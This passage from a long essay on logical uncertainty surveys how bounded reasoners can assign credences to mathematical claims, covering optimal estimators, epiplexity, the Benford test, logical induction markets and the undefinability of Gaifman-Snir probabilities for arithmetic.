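A more useful theorem covers questions that you can generate together with their answers. For instance, suppose you multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. You know the answer, but someone who sees only the product has to factor it. Kosoy's estimator generates a batch of solved examples and runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time. It then runs the program with the lowest total squared error on the new question. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation and use it to fit models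 to ordinary data, so the learning view is literally true for this kind of problem. The estimator doesn't require realizability either, since the program it picks only has to be the best one available.

### How a computation can create information

A credence of one half may mean that no efficient method does better, or that you haven't yet learned a better method. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two by asking how briefly a bounded observer could describe some data X. The description has two parts. A program P assigns probabilities to possible data within a time limit T, and it takes |P| bits to write down. Encoding the actual data with the help of those probabilities then takes about log 1/P(X) further bits, with logarithms in base 2. Let P* be the program that minimises the expected total,

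|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. The remaining term, E[log 1/P*(X)], is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that the observer still can't predict. A long run of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, and an alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either.

In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, applying a fixed procedure to data can never add information to it. That fits a logically omniscient observer, who learns nothing from proofs for the same reason, but not an observer with limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit string, the string contains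 at most 256 bits of Shannon information, because an observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient observer, the time-bounded entropy of such a string is close to its full length.

The generator produces only noise, but other computations produce patterns that a model can learn. The group tested this by training language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they soon predicted the result almost perfectly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are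 tiny programs that take the same amount of computation to run.

The measurements depend on which networks are used, because nobody can search through all programs. If a network fails on rule 30, that shows that this kind of learner found no structure within its budget. A larger budget might let it simulate the rule directly. The group's models mastered rule 30 when they had to predict only eight steps, but they did not master recovering the first row from the final one.

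Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and this matters for the norms of reasoning. If you read two large primes and then their product, the product is no surprise, because you can multiply. If you read the product first, the primes look almost random, because factoring is hard. An ideal reasoner would be equally surprised in total in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that an efficient observer of a suitable one-way function is more surprised in total when it reads the output before the input. They add that no efficient model that fits the forward direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem, which links P(A | B) to P(B | A), because you could use such a model to reverse the function.

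Kosoy's result about conditional estimates doesn't conflict with this, because her reasoner sees the whole question throughout, while the reader of the primes sees different things at different times. But the result does limit how closely a bounded reasoner can follow standard probability theory, because a reasoner with low error comes close to satisfying some laws of probability but has to break others.

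### Which questions belong together

All of these scores depend on which questions come up and how often. If you found 7614829 in a table that you believed to be a list of primes, a credence of 24% that it is prime would be much too low. Kosoy's story also works only if the friend is bad at arithmetic and unlikely to have seen the car before, since otherwise the offer of a bet would be evidence. MacFie accepts that people may place the same question in different classes and so reach different credences. He leaves the choice of distribution to an outside analyst with unlimited computing power, whom a bounded reasoner cannot consult.

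Defenders of the learning view can answer that statisticians face the same difficulty. A driver's chance of having an accident depends on whether the insurer groups her with people of her age or people in her town. Kosoy's theory also reduces disagreement, because any two optimal estimators for the same distribution differ by a vanishing amount on average. But that result concerns averages over ever larger questions, so an estimator could return any value for 7614829 and still be optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what your credence in this bet should be.

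Gottlob Frege raised a deeper doubt about induction from examples in 1884. In a passage that MacFie quotes, he wrote that arithmetic lacks the "uniformity which in other fields can give the method a high degree of reliability". Balls in an urn are alike until you draw them, but every number has its own properties. For example, one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So a list of numbers isn't a random sample in the way a handful of balls is.

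The best reply is that a difference between two numbers matters to a reasoner only if she can use it. Once she has made all the checks her computing resources allow, she can treat the remaining numbers like balls drawn at random from an urn. This is provable in Kosoy's example with two strings of bits, given a suitable one-way function, but for the digits of π it is only a guess that fits the digits computed so far.

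Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, criticize older models of bounded reasoners, which tell an agent to use probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations, for conflating uncertainty with randomness, citing work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass. An agent that made this mistake could assign the wrong probability to the outputs of repeated computations. If you toss a fair coin twice, the chance of two heads is one quarter. But if you run the same program twice, it prints the same bit both times, so someone with a credence of one half in a 1 should also have a credence of one half in two 1s.

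Kosoy's definition avoids this error. The answer to each question is fixed, and only the choice of question is random. If "do both runs print 1?" is a common question in the class, an optimal estimator will handle it well, since the fact that the two programs are the same is easy to notice. The objection applies more strongly to how estimators treat separate questions. Each question gets its own number, and the definition has no rule for how the answer to one should change the estimate for another.

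### The Benford test

A natural way to bring in those connections is to predict a whole sequence of answers with one program. What can go wrong is easier to see in a sequence for which the right credence is clear. Many collections of numbers roughly follow Benford's law, which gives the first digit d a frequency of log10(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for d = 1. Powers of 3 provably follow this law in the long run, and six of the first twenty begin with a 1.

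The notation 3 ↑^1 k means 3^k, and each later operation repeats the one before it. Then 3 ↑^1 3 is 27, 3 ↑^2 3 is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), and 3 ↑^3 3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. All of these are powers of 3, but probably nobody will ever know the first digit of 3 ↑^3 3. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) consider the sentences "The first digit of 3 ↑^n 3 is a 1" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An algorithm that assigns credences to sentences within a time limit passes the Benford test if its credences in these sentences approach log10(2), about 0.301, as n grows.

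An algorithm could pass by having the number written into it, so the challenge is to pass with a general method that isn't told which sentences matter. The target also rests on the unproven assumptions that the numbers 3 ↑^n 3 follow Benford's law and that no quick method predicts some of their first digits.

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, Garrabrant (2015) found that an obvious learning method fails on problems of this kind. The method adapts Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable prediction method that AIXI uses. It computes as many of the early answers as it has time for, then draws programs at random, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all those answers. That program's output is its guess for the next question. Garrabrant had expected the method to succeed, because a program that outputs 1 too often on the Benford sentences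 should eventually lose to a similar program with the right frequency.

His counterexample uses a function f whose value at n is always 0 or 1 and takes about 2^n steps to compute. With less time than that, no algorithm can predict f(n) better than a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/3. He builds a sequence of questions E from it:

- E(2k) = f(2k)
- E(2k + 1) = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Before there is time to compute f, the right credence that the answer is 1 is 1/3 for the even questions and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for the odd ones.

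On questions of the form 10^k, the predictor's credence never settles at the right value, which is still 1/3. By question 10^k, there is time to compute the much earlier value f(2k + 1). If that value is 0, then E(2k + 1) and E(10^k) must be equal. A program that repeats its output for E(2k + 1) needs only one lucky guess to get both right, while a program that makes a fresh guess with the correct odds needs two. Most of the programs that match the true answers are therefore ones that copy. Since these gave a 1 for E(2k + 1) with probability 4/9, the predictor's credence at question 10^k is also 4/9. If f(2k + 1) is 1, the two answers must differ and the credence is 5/9.

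The predictor should revise its old credence in E(2k + 1) after learning f(2k + 1). It can't, because it scores a program by whether its entire record is correct, including guesses the program made with less time to compute. In an earlier post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant suspected that every method that scores whole programs this way must fail. He had no formal proof that his predictor fails when the Benford sentences appear among all other sentences, and wrote only that it "probably fails".

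The failure counts against the idea that a bounded reasoner needs only a standard predictor with a time limit. It doesn't show that learning is the wrong approach, because Garrabrant and colleagues found another learning algorithm that succeeds. They first define an irreducible pattern with probability p. This is a quickly recognisable class of sentences, each provable or disprovable, whose answers look like tosses of a coin with bias p. The definition requires that, if a program W of K(W) bits quickly selects sentences from the class, the share r of true ones among the first m selected must satisfy

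|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks at about the rate at which the frequency of heads settles down in real coin tosses. A longer program gets more leeway, since someone who tries enough complicated rules will find one that seems to work by chance.

Given a new sentence, the algorithm looks for a simple class that contains it and measures how often the settled sentences in that class turned out to be true. It then searches for subsets that also contain the sentence but in which that frequency is clearly different. It returns the credence against which these subsets provide the least evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's credences approach p on every irreducible pattern with probability p, so it passes the Benford test if the sentences about 3 ↑^n 3 form such a pattern.

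Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, describe this as a search for a reference class and relate it to an existing branch of learning theory, in which a forecaster combines the advice of several experts, some of whom specialise in part of the sequence. The repair therefore looks like a better choice of learning method, and it lets the reasoner choose classes for herself. But it is far too slow for practical use, and which classes count as simple still depends on the programming language.

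Kosoy's estimators are also limited on the Benford sentences, which provide only one question for each n and so leave nothing to average over at a given size. Kosoy shows that, for problems of this form, an optimal estimator that works without advice would have to be essentially perfect. MacFie's point about single questions applies at every size. To justify 0.301, a theory has to pool questions across sizes, as the reference-class algorithm does.

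The drawback is that the algorithm ignores the logical connections between sentences. According to the 2016 paper, it isn't designed to satisfy the laws of probability, even in the limit of unlimited computing power. It can give a credence of 0.4 to one sentence and 0.5 to its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues later tried to fix this problem with logical induction.

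## A conjecture that has been tested but not proved

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7 and 100 is 3 + 97. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but nobody has a proof. Passing many tests doesn't guarantee that a conjecture is true. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every whole number n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at n = 906,150,257.

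To form a sensible credence in Goldbach's conjecture, a reasoner has to learn from the cases that computers have settled and respect the logical relations between claims that are still open. Let A be the full conjecture and B the claim that it holds for all even numbers of up to 30 digits. B is also open, but A implies B, so she should be at least as confident of B as of A.

Someone who only counts past successes can get this wrong. She might group A with famous conjectures that no one has refuted in a century and give it 0.95, then group B with claims about 30-digit numbers and give it 0.8. The algorithm that searches for reference classes has the same weakness. Someone who only respects implications could give A a credence of 0.01 and B a credence of 0.02, and never change them no matter how many cases the computers check.

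In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* introduced one paper on logical relations and another on frequencies, and reported that the two solutions were hard to combine.

### Solving each half separately

Earlier work had mostly required credences to obey the laws of probability in the limit of unlimited thought. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that this requirement is too weak. A reasoner could satisfy it while holding absurd credences about a program's output until the program finished running, then switching to the right answer.

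They therefore ask the reasoner to pick up patterns before she can verify them. Write M_n(A) for her credence in A after n rounds of thinking, and call a list of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. A reasoner is inductively coherent if:

- M_n(contradiction) approaches 0.
- M_n(A_n) settles on some value whenever A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on is a quickly computable list in which each sentence provably implies the next.
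- M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) approaches 1 whenever A, B and C are quickly computable lists and, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true (they needn't prove which one).

The condition on sums is the main requirement. If A is a list of theorems, and B and C just repeat a contradiction, then M_n(A_n) must approach 1.

Let G_n be the sentence "10^(10^n) is the sum of two primes". G_1 concerns ten billion and G_2 concerns a googol. The sentences are short, but they get much harder to check, because each number has about ten times as many digits as the one before. If they are all true, each is a theorem, since you could prove it by giving two primes that add up to the number. An inductively coherent reasoner will therefore come to give G_n a credence near 1 by round n, even if she has no proof of the general conjecture and finding the primes would take her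 far longer.

The group's algorithm draws programs at random, favouring short ones, and treats each program's output as a list of mathematical claims. It accepts the list unless it finds a contradiction with the claims already accepted, and it searches longer proofs for contradictions as n grows. The probability it assigns to a sentence is the chance that the sentence ends up among the accepted claims.

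Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no reason to expect the algorithm to assign a credence of 10% to "the googolth digit of π is a 7". The algorithm accepts or rejects a program's claims as a whole, so a program gets no credit for correctly estimating that about one in ten claims of some kind is true.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied the problem of frequencies in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Their forecaster predicts the results of demanding computations after seeing the results of less demanding ones. This is a form of online learning, in which a learner makes predictions one after another and adjusts as the answers come in. The difficulty is that an answer may come arbitrarily long after the prediction.

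An example adapted from *Logical Induction* shows why such delays matter. Suppose claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in a cluster are true if a very distant digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. The forecaster has to predict the whole cluster before learning the digit. A credence of one half is right for every claim.

Suppose the seventh digit, which settles a million claims, is even, so those claims are true. They make up 90% of the 1,111,111 claims so far. The sensible forecaster, who always said one half, has an average Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always said "true" has, by luck, a better score of at most 0.1. If the next digit is odd, ten million claims are false and her score rises to at least 0.9, but someone who always said "false" now beats the sensible forecaster. After every cluster, one of these two stubborn forecasters has a score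 of about 0.1 or less, so the sensible forecaster's average regret compared with the luckier of the two never shrinks to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that even optimal forecasters can face this problem. They propose judging forecasters on sparse sets of predictions, spaced out so that the results are independent. In the example, you could score one claim from each cluster. The forecaster who says one half still scores 0.25, while someone who always says "true" now averages about 0.5, because she is wrong about half the time. The paper's algorithm converges on the best possible predictions, but Garrabrant and colleagues could give only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

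According to MIRI, the methods for one half of the problem didn't seem to help with the other. This is unsurprising because the algorithm for logical relations builds one large set of compatible claims, while the algorithm for frequencies compares track records on separate predictions. Good track records on A and B don't guarantee that the credences in A and B are consistent with each other.

### A market in mathematical sentences

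Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published later that year, combines the two abilities. It works like a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence A is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents represents a credence of 0.9.

A program feeds a stream of theorems into the market. On day n, for instance, the stream might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The stream is like a public database where mathematicians file computer-checked proofs.

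The traders are also programs. Each day a trader reads the prices so far and places orders, in time that grows only polynomially with n. Its orders must vary smoothly with prices, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

Many shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled, so shares are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems proved so far and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses across all days and all these assignments have a limit but its possible gains do not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

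Suppose the sentences G_n about Goldbach's conjecture are all true, but the market sells G_n for 90 cents on day n, for every n. A trader buys one share, waits until the theorem stream settles the sentence, and collects a dollar. It then buys a share in that day's sentence and repeats the process. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than 90 cents of its own money. But it gains 10 cents on each share, so its total gain grows without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way. The same trade works at 99 cents, or at any other price a fixed amount below a dollar, so the price of G_n on day n must approach a dollar.

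Traders can also profit when prices don't match frequencies. If a tenth of π's digits are 7s and shares in "this digit of π is a 7" cost 5 cents, a trader who keeps buying them gains 5 cents per share on average. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 10 cents if no efficient strategy can predict the digits better than this frequency does.

So do logical relations. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture A costs 98 cents, but B, the version for numbers of up to 30 digits, costs only 90. A trader sells a share in A and buys a share in B, and keeps 8 cents. Once the stream contains a proof that A implies B, three possibilities remain:

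| | Owed on A | Received on B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $1 | $1 | $0.08 |
| A false, B true | $0 | $1 | $1.08 |
| A and B both false | $0 | $0 | $0.08 |

The trader gains at least 8 cents in every case, and can repeat the trade each day that the prices stay this way. It can do this without estimating how likely either claim is to be true, and nobody ever has to settle either one.

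Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any theorem stream, some computer program is a logical inductor. Roughly, the program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" over time and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. The resulting credences can reflect complicated relations between sentences long before anyone knows which sentences are true. For example, if there are seven lists of sentences and exactly three of the seven sentences at each position are true, the seven credences eventually add up to about 3, even if no one can tell which three are true. Every logical inductor is also inductively coherent, so this one criterion yields both abilities that MIRI had been unable to combine.

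### Why testing every case may not be enough

So far this concerns the individual cases G_n. The price of Goldbach's conjecture itself approaches a dollar if the axioms prove it and zero if they refute it. The axioms may do neither, in which case the conjecture must be true, because any exception could be found by calculation and would refute it.

In that case the price would never approach a dollar. A trader with one dollar could buy shares in "Goldbach's conjecture is false", spending 50 cents on one share when their price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the conjecture's price did approach a dollar, the price of these shares would approach zero, and the trader would end up with an unlimited number of them for at most one dollar in total. Each share is worth a dollar if the conjecture is false, and the theorem stream never rules that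 out. The trader would therefore exploit the market.

So a logical inductor could see a proof of every case of a true conjecture and remain unsure of the conjecture forever. Many researchers have wanted a reasoner's credence in a universal claim to approach 1 as she sees more of its cases and no exceptions. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can guarantee this while also ending up with logically consistent credences.

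Ordinary induction doesn't have this limitation. Suppose your prior that a machine will print 1 forever is 0.2. Printing 1 forever just means printing 1 at every step, so the prior probability of a run of 1s falls towards 0.2 as the run gets longer. Conditioning on more and more 1s therefore brings your credence that the machine will print 1 forever as close to 1 as you like. Goldbach's conjecture is also just the claim that each even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. But a proof can use only finitely many cases, so the axioms may prove each case separately without proving that there are no exceptions.

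This is better evidence for the separate-theory view than the coin and the digit of π, because here the difference affects a bounded reasoner who does everything right. But it supports only a modest version of the view, because someone betting on particular even numbers would never notice the difference.

### Two readings of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues present logical induction as a way to handle something that probability theory can't, and their strongest argument is how much follows from its criterion. They collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics, some dating back to Good in 1950. They designed the algorithm only to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice, which are two of the 17, and found that ten others followed. Defenders of ordinary probability use the Dutch book argument in a similar way.

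The criterion changes the norms, because it protects a reasoner only from bookmakers with limited computing time. It also changes which possibilities count, because the truth assignments used to value a trader's shares include some that are mathematically impossible but that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. Hacking's personal possibility already allowed for something similar to these counterpossible worlds.

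The method, however, looks like ordinary learning. The algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences without using their meaning. It receives a day's theorems as something like "#92305 or #19666 is true; #8517 is false", to borrow part of an example from *Logical Induction*. It learns from such lists to assign probabilities to arithmetical sentences by combining the outputs of many simple programs, as Solomonoff induction does to predict a string of bits. Logic comes in only through the theorem stream and the requirement that truth assignments obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

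Garrabrant and colleagues call the framework "not even specific to the domain of logic". If the numbered items were pixels from a webcam, the algorithm would learn to predict the picture. If some numbers were set aside for pixels and others for sentences, one market could learn about both at once. Kosoy pursued a similar idea in a January 2017 post, "A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction", which LessWrong lists on its page about *logical uncertainty*. Measure theory is the general mathematics behind probability, and it doesn't depend on sentences or proofs.

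Logical induction differs from most ways of combining experts' predictions, in which each expert predicts the outcome and the learner gives more weight to those who have done well. In logical induction, the experts are traders who see the combined prediction and bet against its mistakes. A trader that knows only that A should have the same price as "not not A" can improve the prices without understanding A. But this kind of betting is just as useful outside mathematics. In an election market, someone who knows nothing about politics can profit when the candidates' prices add up to more than a dollar.

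The learning view explains the method better. The norm is new, but it suits anyone who has too little time to work out what their beliefs imply, whether about primes or the weather. The theorem stream is harder to explain away on this view. A learner who only runs programs and reads their outputs would see that one number after another is the sum of two primes, but the stream also contains facts such as "A implies B". She could run a program that checks proofs, but she would still have to learn that, given a valid proof of "A implies B", her credence in B should be at least as high as her credence in A.

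### Rationality without the logic

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions and leaves out the logic. The theory drops the assumption of logical omniscience. That assumption leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as can happen in a game where other players predict what the agent will do.

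Their agent learns from hypotheses that predict high rewards. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predicted rewards arrive. Suppose that each day the agent can take 60 cents or accept a bet that pays a dollar if G_n is true, and that a bookmaker with a much faster computer settles the bet overnight. One hypothesis might predict that accepting the bet will earn a dollar. If the agent tests this repeatedly and keeps receiving the dollar, it should learn to accept the bet without needing a theorem stream or a credence in G_n.

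This shows that an agent can learn to act well on mathematical facts without a special theory of mathematical belief, provided it receives rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for several such agents interacting. In game theory, a folk theorem describes which outcomes repeated play can sustain.

A bet on Goldbach's conjecture as a whole may never be settled. An agent that tests hypotheses by whether their predicted payouts arrive would then have no way to learn whether to trust a hypothesis about the conjecture. A logical inductor can still give the conjecture a sensible price relative to other claims, because a trader can profit from inconsistent prices without waiting for a proof or disproof. Using the logical relations between claims is therefore most helpful for questions that may never be settled.

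### What the criterion leaves open

Kosoy sets a different standard in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She proposes that an agent has learned a fact "when its behavior is optimal conditional on this fact". A good theory should therefore guarantee that an agent ends up acting well and specify how quickly. It should also apply to agents with realistic computing power. Logical induction falls short of this standard in several ways.

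The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee anything about achieving goals, because a logical inductor sets prices and doesn't act. You could build an agent that consults one, but the criterion doesn't ensure that the agent would earn much.

The criterion also gives no useful rate of learning. In the trade on G_n, suppose a sentence bought on day n takes until day 10^n to settle. The trader buys on day 1 and makes its first 10 cents on day 10. It then buys again and makes the next 10 cents on day 10^10, about 27 million years later. A trader who held several shares at once would earn more, but the criterion still sets no deadline for correcting the price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can change every price on any finite number of days, however absurdly, and the market will still be a logical inductor, so you can't conclude from bad prices so far that a market fails the criterion.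 *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* makes the related criticism that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

The algorithm is also infeasible to run. Its traders have to be efficient, but the market that pools them doesn't, and its inventors describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". A logical inductor also doesn't improve its own method of learning. Users can't direct it to focus on Goldbach's conjecture, and it has no method for choosing which related questions would be most useful to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that another program could direct the work and use a logical inductor to identify which facts are likely to be relevant.

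One reply is that researchers first had to define what it means to do this kind of reasoning well. In 2016 the field had a long list of desirable properties, some of which conflicted, and no agreement on what would count as a solution. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but it gave researchers a clear idea of ideal prediction, and its basic method of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in practical statistics. Logical induction might become useful in the same way.

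This answers the complaint about running time well, since a definition doesn't have to be fast. It also partly answers the demand for regret bounds. In the example with clusters of claims, the forecaster who always said one half was right, but her average regret never went to zero. Anyone who judges reasoning about mathematics by regret has to decide which predictions to score when the answers come very late. Kosoy's own standard is demanding too, and she acknowledges that the environments known to allow efficient learning are too simple to represent the real world.

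The reply is weaker against the objection that there is no deadline. If a definition of good reasoning allows any mistake for any finite length of time, we can't use it to judge whether a particular reasoner is doing well today. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about goals, because an agent with accurate prices for every sentence in arithmetic would still not know which ones matter to its goals.

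## Assigning a probability to every sentence of arithmetic

A logical inductor's prices can violate the laws of probability on any given day and satisfy them only in the limit. A more coherent reasoner would start with a credence in every sentence of arithmetic, obey the laws from the first day, and revise her credences only by conditioning. This is possible for a drawer of loaded dice but not for arithmetic, and the theorems that rule it out are the best evidence that deductive structure needs special treatment.

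The philosopher Hilary Putnam framed the problem in 1956, while writing about inductive logic, the project of measuring how far evidence supports a hypothesis by assigning probabilities to sentences. He wanted its language to be rich enough for the hypotheses of empirical science, so it had to include at least arithmetic. Kepler's third law, for example, relates the square of a planet's year to the cube of its distance from the sun. He also thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine", and a machine can only use probabilities it can work out.

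### Why no formula can define the probabilities

In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published a framework that goes a long way towards Putnam's goal. They took the language of arithmetic and added empirical terms, such as W(n) for "the nth swan we observe is white". In their possible worlds, the swans vary but the numbers don't. Every world contains exactly the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the usual addition and multiplication. Credences must meet three conditions:

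- A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
- If two sentences are never true together, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that every number has some property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0, 1, 2, ..., n all have it.

Logicians call the last of these Gaifman's condition. The prior that gave the machine a 0.2 probability of printing 1 forever satisfied it, because the probability of an unbroken run of 1s fell towards 0.2 as the run got longer.

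Arithmetic is the same in every world, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. This makes the probabilities impossible to define, even if you only need arithmetic to describe something empirical, such as swans. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a short proof of this result, which Gaifman and Snir had stated without proof.

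The proof uses a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Each sentence of arithmetic is assigned a code number, and Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic holds for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, you could use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence L that is true exactly when the formula fails for L's code number. If L were true, the formula would fail for a true sentence, and if L were false, the formula would hold for a false one.

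Suppose some formula of arithmetic defines a Gaifman-Snir probability P, meaning that it determines the value of P for every sentence to any number of decimal places.

1. Every true sentence of arithmetic has P = 1, because it is true in every world.
2. Every false one has P = 0, because its negation is true and the two probabilities add up to 1.
3. The formula "x is the code number of an arithmetical sentence with P = 1" therefore holds for the true sentences and no others.
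4. Tarski's theorem rules out such a formula, so no formula defines P.

Arithmetic can't define these probabilities, which is worse than their being uncomputable. It can define many things that no program can compute, such as the set of programs that never halt.

Gaifman and Snir proposed a weaker standard, under which a probability counts as definable if a formula defines it for plain combinations of observations, such as "swan 3 is white and swan 5 is not". They proved that the credences in these combinations determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this standard abandons Putnam's demand for a rich language, since the combinations contain no arithmetic beyond the names of the numbers. One could instead keep some of the arithmetic, but for a computable prior that would leave only sentences in which every "all" and "some" stops at a stated number, such as Goldbach's conjecture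 for numbers of up to 30 digits. A finite calculation could settle all of these.

### The assumption that causes the trouble

Mercier and colleagues prove that you can't solve the problem by dropping only Gaifman's condition if every world contains just the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, because the other two conditions then imply it. If some swan in such a world isn't white, it must be swan 0, swan 1, swan 2 or a later one. The probability of a non-white swan is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n swans isn't white.

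Gaifman's condition is enough to cause the trouble even if you require certainty only about what the standard axioms of arithmetic prove. Your credence in Goldbach's conjecture, for example, must still match its truth value. If the conjecture is true, the axioms prove each case, so any finite number of cases together has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition the whole conjecture does too. If it is false, the axioms refute it, so its probability is 0.

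The twin prime conjecture takes one more step. It is the claim that, for every n, there is a pair of twin primes above n. If there is a pair above some particular n, the axioms prove it. If there isn't, they prove for each m that there is no pair between n and m, and Gaifman's condition then makes you certain that there is no pair above n. So you have the right answer for every n, and applying the condition again gives you the right answer for the conjecture. Finitely many steps like these are enough for any sentence of arithmetic, so you end up certain of the truth about all of them, including any that the axioms can't settle. Tarski's theorem then applies to your credences as before.

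This counts in favour of the separate-theory view because the condition is so reasonable for observations. To say that all swans are white seems to be to say that the first is white, and the second, and so on. Mercier and colleagues point out that an empiricist may well want no uncertainty to remain once every observation is in. In arithmetic, the same rule demands more than logical omniscience, because it requires certainty about sentences that are not theorems. A logical inductor avoids this demand by violating the condition, which also allows it to give Goldbach's conjecture a probability below 1 even after every case has been proved.

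### Certainty about theorems only

Mercier and colleagues therefore require probability 1 only for sentences the axioms prove, rather than for all true sentences, and they no longer fix which numbers a world contains. The probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of the probabilities of A and B only when the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true. This allows worlds where Goldbach's conjecture fails at a number larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on), provided the axioms don't rule those worlds out.

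Some probability assignments that meet these weaker conditions are definable in arithmetic. We can construct one by starting with the set of all theorems and going through a list of every sentence in the language. We add each sentence if it is consistent with the set so far, and otherwise add its negation. The resulting set is consistent and contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. We then give the sentences in the set probability 1 and all others probability 0.

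A reasoner with these credences could never learn anything, because conditioning doesn't change a credence of 0 or 1. To allow learning, we can build one such set that includes "the first swan is white" and another that includes its negation, then mix them with weights of, say, 0.7 and 0.3. Seeing that the first swan is white raises the credence in that sentence from 0.7 to 1 and changes the credence in every other sentence on which the two sets disagree.

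No program can carry out this construction directly, because a search for a contradiction may never end. But a program can proceed as if there is no contradiction and revise its answers if it finds one. Its answer for any given sentence eventually stops changing. Functions whose values a program can reach in this way are called limit computable.

Mercier and colleagues think this still fails Putnam's demand for accessible probabilities. You can't tell at any stage how close the program's current answer is, or even whether it is too high or too low, and nobody can say how long to wait for a given accuracy. Much of statistics also relies on long-run guarantees, but with known rates of convergence. To halve the typical error in an estimated frequency, for example, you need about four times as much data.

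They also prove that you can't do better, because no program can compute such a probability to any desired accuracy. If a program could, it could go through the list of sentences again and choose each sentence or its negation so that all its choices together always have positive probability. If the choices so far have probability 0.3, the two ways to continue have probabilities that add up to 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. The program could compute both to within 0.05 and pick one whose estimate is at least 0.1. By repeating this, it would generate a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem and settles every question, which the strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

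No program can even give lower bounds that rise steadily toward each sentence's probability. A lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on that of A, so such a program would let you compute both probabilities.

Hacking and Garber had complained that logical omniscience is too strict a requirement for people. No computer, however fast, could meet it for arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues suggest a middle ground using "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. A reasoner might not know every theorem, but if she has learned A and that A implies B, she should be certain of B. Their impossible worlds are much like counterpossible worlds, and the requirement resembles the one Garber imposed on his pocket calculator.

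### Uncomputable ideals for ordinary data

Defenders of the learning view can reply that uncomputable ideals are normal in learning theory. Solomonoff induction is one, and it has nothing to do with proving theorems. Its predictions become correct if some computable distribution produces the data, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, describes it as arguably solving the problem of induction.

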